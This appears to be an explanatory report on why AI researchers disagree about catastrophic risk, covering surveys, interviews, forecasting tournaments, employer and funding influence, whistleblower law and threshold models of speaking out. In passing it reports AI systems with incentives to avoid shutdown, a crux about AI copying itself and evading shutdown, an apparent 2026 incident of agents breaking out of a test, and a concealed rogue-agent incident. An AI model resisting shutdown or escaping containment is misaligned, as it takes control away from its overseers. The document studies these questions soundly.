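| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
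| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The abstract rounds the first figure to 78%. This high figure is poor evidence of alarm, because 43% thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone could reasonably agree with both if they think the danger is real but the headlines exaggerate it.

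Field finds that beliefs fall into two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect self-preservation drives and to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

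These are clusters of beliefs, though, so respondents need not fall into two camps. The chart of the clusters links any two answers with a correlation of at least 0.25, which can be quite weak, so many respondents presumably hold some beliefs from each cluster.

The averages also suggest that safety researchers and academics disagree more about human control than about how AI systems will behave. The two groups were only about a third of a point apart on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, which is close to the claim of instrumental convergence, but more than one and a half points apart on whether people can always turn off a badly behaved system. Academics who had never learned the term often accepted something like the idea, but they were less sure that it would defeat human control.

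Some respondents rejected the premise about goals. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one wrote that large language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another thought the real danger was unethical corporations. Teaching people the terminology would not answer these objections to the argument.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others. People who knew instrumental convergence better also tended to be less likely to think catastrophic risks were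 overstated (correlation −0.23).

Knowing the arguments may have made these researchers more concerned, but they may also have read the arguments because they were already concerned. If Renata, the invented researcher with a 5% estimate of extinction, looked up instrumental convergence because the 5% bothered her, the survey would record her as both informed and worried, even though reading hadn't caused her worry. A third factor may also lead researchers both to worry and to read. Someone who believes AGI is coming has a reason to do both, and someone who works in AI safety has probably done plenty of both.

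The third possibility is a serious problem because of how Field recruited respondents. Judging by the published percentages, only about eight were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship. If those eight knew instrumental convergence well and most other respondents barely knew it, those eight alone could produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

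The gap on the off switch also shrinks. About 26 people knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, and about four of them thought people could always turn AI off. If the 26 included all eight safety researchers and none of those eight agreed, the share among the other 18 was 22%. That is still well below 41%, but it represents only about four people. The gap on whether AIs will be mere tools amounts to about three people.

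A survey of 111 people is enough to show that many researchers do not know the vocabulary of AI safety, because 63% is far from zero even with a generous margin of error. But it is too small to separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of working in the field. Field also acknowledges that the 10% who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject.

### Reading the arguments

Field also ran an experiment that could in principle separate the explanations, by randomly assigning each respondent one of four texts to read. Three were warnings: an essay by Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older essay on dangerous technologies, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

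Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and no text clearly did better than the others. Field suggests that people may be defensive about their beliefs. A simpler explanation is that the experiment was small. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so an average shift of half a point could have gone undetected. The reading also took less than five minutes, which is rarely long enough to change someone's view of humanity's future.

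Respondents found Russell's essay the most convincing. An earlier pilot gives a better idea of which arguments researchers like. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked roughly 28 researchers who had published at leading conferences to rate eight readings and talks. The researchers preferred technical pieces by others in their field. They rated a series by Jacob Steinhardt highest and a talk on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lowest. Many wanted empirical evidence and disliked speculation, philosophy and appeals to fear.

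However, the ratings covered how much people liked a piece, agreed with it and learned from it, not whether it changed their minds. Some of the popular pieces also argued less directly for existential risk, as one reader of the results pointed out, and more modest claims are easier to agree with.

### Talking through the arguments

Vael Gates discussed the safety arguments one-on-one with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all of them had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates asked what they thought of two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers called the first argument valid, and the same number called the second valid.

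Those counts overstate acceptance, because a researcher who called an argument valid once and later rejected it still counts as accepting it. At least 18 people both accepted and rejected the first argument in the same conversation. The most common objections to the second argument were that developers would not give a system such a goal, and that people or other AI systems would monitor it. Seventeen interviewees said they were more worried about people misusing AI.

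The interviews help test Field's explanation because Gates explained the arguments to every researcher. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment before. Among those who had, about 63% accepted the first argument, compared with about 53% of those who had not. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates describes the link between prior familiarity and sympathy for the arguments as weak but fairly robust. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more sympathetic (correlation 0.37), so the academic environment may also influence both knowledge and concern.

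Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is a striking result for a conversation of less than an hour, but Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had moved. About 45% of those who had accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of those who had not. Some in the second group may have come to accept the argument, and others may have found better reasons for rejecting it. The interviews also had no comparison group, and few of the people invited had agreed to take part.

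The Harvard event gives clearer evidence of which way people's views move, although its audience was not made up of machine-learning researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compared the answers the same 89 people gave before and after a talk by Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superhuman AI, and a discussion that included counterarguments. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

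The newcomers had probably heard something new, while the experts had already taken the arguments into account. The audience may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the paper's two authors. Before the event, familiarity with the arguments had no clear relationship to people's estimates, which counts against the idea that knowing the arguments reliably makes people worry. This is weak evidence about researchers, though, because the audience was self-selected.

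### Four months of debate

If people disagree about AI risk because they don't know the other side's arguments, they should converge when given plenty of time to debate. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 experts and superforecasters worked through four stages of discussion and forecasting. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

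AI experts and superforecasters hardly converged during the tournament. The experts' final median probability of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. For an AI-caused catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports in its summary that participants exchanged millions of words, and calls the lack of convergence the tournament's most puzzling scientific question.

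In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions, especially on long-run questions where events would not soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. Such bias may partly explain why participants failed to converge, but they could have failed to converge without it. If events of the next few years reveal little about extinction by 2100, even careful reasoners who start far apart will stay apart for a long time.

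The writer Scott Alexander offered another explanation, which was that many participants had never heard the arguments before and couldn't absorb them in a few months while also discussing a dozen other topics. Some of the "AI experts" may not have known the arguments either.

### Eight weeks on one question

The institute designed its next project partly to test that objection. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of the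 concerned group.

The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

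| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, still more than 160 times the sceptics' at the end. Even this small fall may not have been due to debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. One moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people would survive, and one gave no reason.

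By the end, the participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of them poorly explains the remaining disagreement. But the project does not show that arguments never change minds, because its organisers picked sceptics who had stayed below 1% during the tournament, which excluded anyone the tournament had persuaded. Only two of the 11 sceptics were experts in a relevant field, so the result is better evidence about superforecasters than about machine-learning researchers.

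Small shifts are also common in projects of this kind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations and found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

### What well-informed people still disagree about

In larger surveys, worried and unworried respondents differ in whether they expect AGI, but these two groups did not. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed much more about what would follow and how quickly. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

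The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The concerned group gave a median 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being. Some of this agreement comes from counting more kinds of disaster. But the medians were 32% and 1% for AI killing more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, so the longer period probably matters more than the broader definition. Many sceptics thought AI might go very badly, but well after the lifetimes of the people now working on it.

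The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly. They pointed out that killing every human, including those in remote places, would be difficult, and they expected society to respond to warning signs. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out when humans spread across the continents, and reasoned that something more intelligent than humans might drive us extinct too.

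The groups also differed in how far they trusted long chains of argument. Suppose a case for catastrophe has five steps, all of which must hold. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives the whole argument a 33% chance, while someone who gives each step 50% ends up at 3%. Two people can therefore understand every step, differ modestly on each, and reach estimates ten times apart. A sceptic may also suspect that the argument has left out a step that would fail. A concerned participant can reply that there may be several routes to disaster, so the failure of one argument doesn't rule it out.

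This difference affects what each group would accept as evidence. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates and would usually be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, the independent evaluator, or a similar organisation would find AI systems that could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics had not found the theoretical arguments persuasive, but they would take such a demonstration seriously. The concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without one.

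Even so, the participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from an average of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the other leading cruxes mattered to one group but not the other. The concerned group wanted to know how well alignment research would go, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI would help create lethal technologies or seek power in harmful ways. Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds.

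The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was closer to the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for than anything they could have seen in 2023. But escaping from a test is easier than surviving outside it, so a sceptic could reasonably raise their estimate of the risk after the break-in and still keep it below 1%.

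## Do employers and funding shape what researchers believe and say?

Researchers who know the same arguments may still reach different conclusions because of who pays them. Four common accounts describe how working at an AI company relates to a researcher's views, and they differ even on whether to expect company researchers to be calmer or more alarmed than others.

One account is that money leads researchers to play the risk down, though not necessarily by lying. Frontier labs pay partly with a stake in the company, which could lose value if governments restricted its products. If Renata, the invented researcher who makes language models cheaper to train, owned $1 million of her employer's shares, she might look harder for flaws in the arguments for danger than in the arguments against it. Money could also affect what she does without changing what she believes. She might stay even if she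 was frightened, because resigning would cost her a lot and barely reduce the risk.

Many critics suspect that companies encourage talk of catastrophe because saying a system could end the world makes it seem powerful, which attracts investors.

Researchers' beliefs may also affect where they choose to work. People who expect AI to transform the world have good reason to join the companies building it, and those who fear it may choose the lab they think is most careful. Lab researchers may also know more, since they use new models before the public does and see failures that their employers have not announced.

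| Account | What it predicts about lab researchers | What would help test it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and equity | They are calmer than equally informed outsiders | Whether people grow more worried after they leave and sell their shares |
| Flattering the product | They sound more alarmed in public than in private | Comparing public statements with anonymous answers |
| Selection | They held their views before they joined | Surveying people before and after they take the job |
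| Inside evidence | They change their views after joining | Whether outsiders come to agree once they see the same evidence |

### Interviews at labs and universities

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The rest worked at other companies or non-profits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered AI systems that do AI research, including whether such systems could set off runaway growth in AI's abilities.

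Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen worried that it would amplify every other danger, and 17 that AI would advance faster than people and institutions could respond. At least four of the nine academics were among the 20, since only five researchers did not name this risk.

The lab researchers and academics differed more on how AI would come to automate research. Most lab researchers saw a clear path through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but a larger group, mostly academics, thought it possible but had little concern about it.

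The lab researchers were not calmer than the academics, which is evidence against the simplest version of the pay account, that pay leads researchers to play down the risk. Equity might still help explain their confidence about the path to automation, since the belief that AI will soon be very capable is good for a share price. It is much harder to see how equity would make them worry about the result.

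The interviews are also evidence against the idea that fear is only marketing. They were anonymous, and lab researchers said their colleagues regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work and their leaders encouraged it. The fear is probably sincere, but a company that needs to impress investors could still produce sincere believers, because people who hear bold forecasts at work every day may come to accept them. One interviewee, a startup founder, said the labs had to raise another $20 billion every year and that managing investors' expectations was key to raising it.

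Selection and evidence seen inside the labs are better explanations. Some lab researchers said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, a later essay about the interviews, Field (2026) points out that people can believe in recursive self-improvement without expecting it to go badly. The labs may therefore attract people who expect powerful AI, whether they are hopeful or frightened. This would explain why lab researchers expect faster progress. Explaining why so many are worried would require a further kind of selection, such as worried people choosing a lab known for its safety work.

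A former lab researcher attributed the difference to experience, saying that people inside the labs remembered the arguments sceptics had made two and four years earlier and had watched those arguments fail. Conitzer's difficulty in naming tasks still far beyond AI suggests that progress since the interviews has also been closer to what the lab researchers expected. This supports the idea that they were responding to evidence they saw at work, although committed believers would have made the same forecast without such evidence.

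Lab researchers can also learn about accidents before outsiders do. The opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept at least one incident involving rogue agents quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. During those weeks, employees who knew had a reason for concern that academics lacked.

The interviews are more useful for suggesting explanations than for measuring how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed. They found ten of them through recommendations and contacts made at the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which trains alignment researchers and also paid for the study. People recruited that way may be unusually concerned about AI risk. Each person was also interviewed only once, so the interviews cannot show whether the lab researchers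 changed their minds after being hired.

### Company researchers in the UCL survey

Company researchers appear calmer in the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues expected answers to differ between universities, firms and the public sector because their incentives differ. Researchers in firms were more likely to think the public was too anxious about AI's risks, and their own greatest worries differed somewhat from those of university researchers.

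| Greatest worry | Firms | Universities and research organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | 7% | 4% |
| Jobs | 9% | 7% |
| Environment | 0% | 2% |

The pay account predicts both the belief that the public worries too much and the lack of concern about AI's environmental impact. The answers about jobs are evidence against it, because job losses are a harm that AI companies' own products may cause. But the gap in those answers could be due to chance, since at most about 850 of them came from firms, which gives the difference a margin of error of at least two percentage points either way.

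The higher figure for hype counts against the idea that company researchers generally believe or welcome exaggeration about AI. They may see the effects of hype more often, for example when customers expect a product to do more than it can. Firms may also employ more people who doubt that AGI is coming, and these people were much more likely to name hype.

The sectors hardly differed on several other questions. Similar shares agreed that most people do not understand the potential risks of AI, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Their views on considering how AI affects different groups in society also did not differ significantly. In universities, 47% thought AI companies should need the creator's explicit permission to train on text or images, compared with 43% in industry. If company pay strongly shaped opinion, the gap on this question should have been larger,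 because such a rule would cost AI companies a great deal.

O'Donovan and colleagues report no difference between sectors in how often people named existential risk. But the company researchers in their sample could work for any firm whose staff post papers online, and probably few of them built frontier models. The UCL results and the interviews are therefore compatible, since employees of ordinary technology companies may be a little calmer than academics while frontier-lab researchers are more alarmed.

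### What researchers believe and what they say

Researchers can lose a job or a large sum of money over a public statement, but not over a survey answer given in confidence. Employers could therefore affect what researchers say publicly about AI risk even if they did not influence what researchers believe.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. Guests from industry were less likely than other guests to reach pessimistic conclusions, after controlling for topic. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies encouraged talk of catastrophe to promote their products. However, the result combines all topics, including jobs and friendship as well as extinction, and the host chose the guests. Koçak and colleagues also warn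 that what speakers say may not match their private reasoning.

Contracts can keep researchers' opinions out of public view. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that scientists at technology companies generally sign extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. A company can then release its reassuring results and hold back the others without falsifying anything. Outsiders who read only the published papers would see less reason for concern than the people who did the research.

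A non-disclosure agreement protects confidential information. Under a non-disparagement agreement, signers promise not to criticise the company, even if the criticism reveals no secrets. If former employees have signed one, their silence is very little evidence of whether they are worried.

OpenAI's use of lifelong non-disparagement agreements became public in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving the company, refused to sign one and so risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that the company backed down after media coverage. Kokotajlo's willingness to risk so much money is strong evidence of his concern. It also suggests that others with similar concerns may have signed and kept quiet.

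In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help. Those laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. The letter asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that covered risk, let employees raise concerns anonymously, and not punish those who went public after other channels had failed.

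The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company is punishing dissent. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the stated reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

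The researchers feared that the company's statements about the firings had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. The statements could have this effect even if OpenAI's account is correct, because an employee who cannot tell which side is right may decide that silence is safer. Still, lab employees can speak collectively when their employers approve. Over a thousand did so in *Pacing the Frontier*, which both OpenAI and Anthropic formally endorsed, according to Field.

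### Whistleblower protection in 2026

US law gives limited protection to whistleblowers at AI companies. No single federal law covers all whistleblowers. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific" public danger, but only by federal employees. Protection for private-sector employees generally depends on the kind of wrongdoing they report. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though New York's goes further.

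Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned a government agency before July 2026 that the company's agents might break out of a test. Their reason is that running the test was not obviously illegal.

California's SB 53 protects some warnings about catastrophic AI risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. This protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing serious safety risks, so Renata would probably not qualify.

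The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI employees. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and that version also covers contractors. As of 20 August 2026, Congress had passed neither. Sayidali and colleagues are campaigning for stronger protection but acknowledge that the proposals already get most things right.

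Even the federal bill would not protect every expression of concern. It might protect an engineer who warned that a particular model could escape its test environment. It probably would not protect a researcher who simply said AI had a 5% chance of causing human extinction, because that danger is not specific enough.

### Grants, computing power and reputation

Academics have no shares in a frontier lab to protect, but they need grants, publications and their colleagues' respect. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that academics felt they could not discuss recursive self-improvement without losing funding. This is second-hand evidence from someone at a company, but a PhD student also said that raising the subject at a university could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, in which someone who doesn't criticise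 an idea appears not to know enough.

Some academics may therefore be more concerned than they seem. The pressure may be easing, since the leading conference ICLR hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026.

Universities also depend on technology companies for money and computing power. One respondent to the UCL survey worried that only rich organisations could afford the hardware for large models, leaving everyone else out of the research. Most respondents thought the industry played too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies receive more citations. Citations help academics win jobs and grants, so this could strengthen the industry's influence. But the companies may also be good at choosing strong researchers, so their funding may not be the reason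 these papers are influential.

Funding can change a field without changing anybody's mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". Suppose 50 of 100 professors are worried about catastrophe and 50 are not, and a company funds 20 of the unworried. Those 20 can hire more students and publish more papers, which helps them win further grants and places on hiring committees. After ten years the field looks less worried, even though every professor has been honest and the company never told anyone what to write.

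Philanthropic money could have the opposite effect. Foundations that worry about existential risk pay for fellowships and safety research, and a researcher who thinks the danger is imaginary is less likely to apply or be chosen. Some of the evidence about researchers' opinions also depends on such money. MATS paid for the 25 interviews, and Open Philanthropy funded the eight-week project in which sceptics and concerned participants debated AI risk. The field's funders are therefore more likely to support studies of extinction than studies of other harms, but their funding does not make the results wrong. The sceptics in the eight-week project reportedly barely changed their views.

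Nobody appears to have measured how much either kind of funding shifts researchers' estimates of catastrophe. However, several AI safety and ethics experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) questioned the rigour and neutrality of industry research. One, a policy manager at a non-profit, preferred to fund students at universities, which can offer ethical oversight and more neutral research. The study also stresses that companies have talented researchers and data on how people use AI that outsiders cannot easily get.

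### The evidence from drug trials

Medicine has much better evidence about sponsorship, because most clinical trials name their funders and many test similar treatments. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* describes a 2012 review by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research. The review combined 48 earlier studies and found that industry-funded research was 1.32 times as likely as independently funded research to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44). Cochrane updated the review in 2017 to include 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that the update's findings were the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews.

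The 2012 review found no difference between industry-funded trials and others in the risk of bias, meaning the chance that weaknesses in a trial's methods had distorted its result. Industry-funded researchers may instead have drawn conclusions their data did not justify. A reader who checked only the usual measures of quality could therefore miss the sponsor's influence.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80% of trials funded jointly by industry and others. These figures do not show that money changed the results, since companies may choose to fund trials of drugs that already look likely to work. The pattern varies between fields. Of 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, five found a significant link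 with positive results and six did not.

The evidence from medicine applies best to cases where an AI company tests its own product. A lab that evaluates its own model before release has a clear interest in finding it safe, much as a drug company has in finding that its drug works. A favourable result from such a test deserves more caution than the same result from an independent evaluator, even if the methods look equally good.

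The drug-trial result carries over much less well to researchers' private estimates of catastrophe. It is based on what researchers publish, whereas a survey tries to measure what they believe. A drug company almost always wants a positive result, but an AI company might gain from seeming either safe or dangerously powerful. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* adds that less is known about how industry funding affects basic science, which is closer than drug trials are to much machine-learning research. So the 1.32 from drug trials cannot be used to correct a lab researcher's estimate of extinction, or even to tell whether that estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

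## How do colleagues' opinions spread or silence concern?

Researchers also learn from one another which opinions are safe to express. A worried researcher who never hears colleagues mention catastrophe may conclude that none of them are worried and stay quiet too. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which many people in a group privately hold a view but wrongly think few others do.

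Suppose six of the ten people in a laboratory think AI could cause a catastrophe. Each of the six expects the others to laugh at the idea, so nobody raises it over lunch. After a year, this silence looks to all six like good evidence that their colleagues are unconcerned. One frank conversation could then change how everyone talks about AI, even if nobody's beliefs about it changed.

A PhD student told Field and colleagues that talking about recursive self-improvement could get someone mocked as a crackpot. Such fear of mockery amounts to pluralistic ignorance only if people are also wrong about how many colleagues agree with them. To test for that, researchers have to ask survey respondents both what they think and what they believe their colleagues think.

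### What language researchers expected of their colleagues

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Their results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Respondents agreed or disagreed with 32 statements, then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree with each, choosing from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Michael and colleagues averaged these guesses, treating each as the midpoint of its range.

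The conference version, presented a year later (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023), charts the results for every statement. These are the ones closest to the dispute about AI risk, plus two for comparison. The shares exclude the few people who took no side.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
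| Understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
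| The field should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% |

In the 2022 survey, roughly a third of language researchers took the possibility of catastrophe seriously, and respondents' average guess at that share was only one percentage point too high. So this survey, the best evidence available, does not show pluralistic ignorance about catastrophic risk.

The average guess can be accurate even when many individual guesses are far off. If half the respondents had guessed 10% and the other half 64%, the average would also have been 37%, but half of them would have badly underestimated their colleagues' concern. Something like this happened with regulation, where the average guess was close but 31% of respondents chose the lowest range, 0–20%. Across all the statements, a typical respondent's guess was off by about 20 percentage points, and those who felt completely confident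 did slightly worse than everyone else.

People who are unsure also tend to guess near the middle. Average guesses for the 32 statements ranged from 35% to 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. An opinion held by about a third of the field is therefore easier to guess correctly than a very rare or very common one. However, the average guess of 37% for belief in a possible catastrophe was among the lowest in the survey, so respondents recognised it as a minority view.

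Respondents were most mistaken about scaling. They thought nearly half of their colleagues expected bigger versions of existing techniques to solve practically any important problem, but only 17% did. Michael and colleagues suspect that social media and a few prominent voices make some opinions seem more common than they are. In 2022, a researcher who doubted the power of scaling could easily have felt outnumbered, even though a large majority of colleagues shared that doubt.

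Researchers also underestimated by 16 percentage points the share of colleagues who expected AI to transform society. Their average guess was still above half, so few of those who held this view can have felt alone in it.

The opinions in a researcher's own circle may matter more than the average opinion in the field. A catastrophe seemed plausible to 46% of women and 53% of respondents who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority in NLP. A researcher whose friends in the field mostly belong to these groups would hear the worry more often. Most respondents followed NLP discussions on Twitter, and 37% had heard of the survey there, so respondents may have been unusually familiar with public arguments.

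Researchers can stay silent even when they judge their colleagues' opinions correctly. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids an important topic because reviewers might not value it. If 64% of potential reviewers think an AI catastrophe is implausible, a researcher who knows this has reason enough to choose another subject for a first paper.

### Thresholds for speaking out

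Whether someone speaks may depend less on how many colleagues agree than on how many have already spoken. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) modeled such choices in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter's main example is a riot, where the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but the model covers any choice between two actions. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with it. A PhD student probably also has a higher threshold than a tenured professor for signing a letter about AI.

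Imagine 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, so the person with threshold 1 joins in. Two people have now acted, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

If the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters drops from 100 to one.

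Granovetter writes this as an equation. Let r(t) be the share of the group that has acted by step t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or less. Then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Action stops spreading when F(r) = r, where r is the number of people who have acted and F(r) is the number whose threshold is r or less. In the original crowd, each person who acts triggers one more, until everyone has joined the riot. In the altered crowd, the riot stops after one person because nobody else has a threshold of 1 or less.

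Granovetter suggests that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the altered one as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same. He concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

For AI, this means that a letter with a thousand signatures and one with ten could come from equally worried groups of researchers. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe a more extreme case, in which everyone has a threshold of 1. Each person would act if one other person did, so nobody acts, and an outsider would see no sign that the group was almost entirely willing to.

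A rush of signatures is equally poor evidence that people have changed their minds. Suppose Renata, the invented researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, would sign a letter once 20 people at her company had signed it. She would then sign when the count reached 20, without having changed her estimate.

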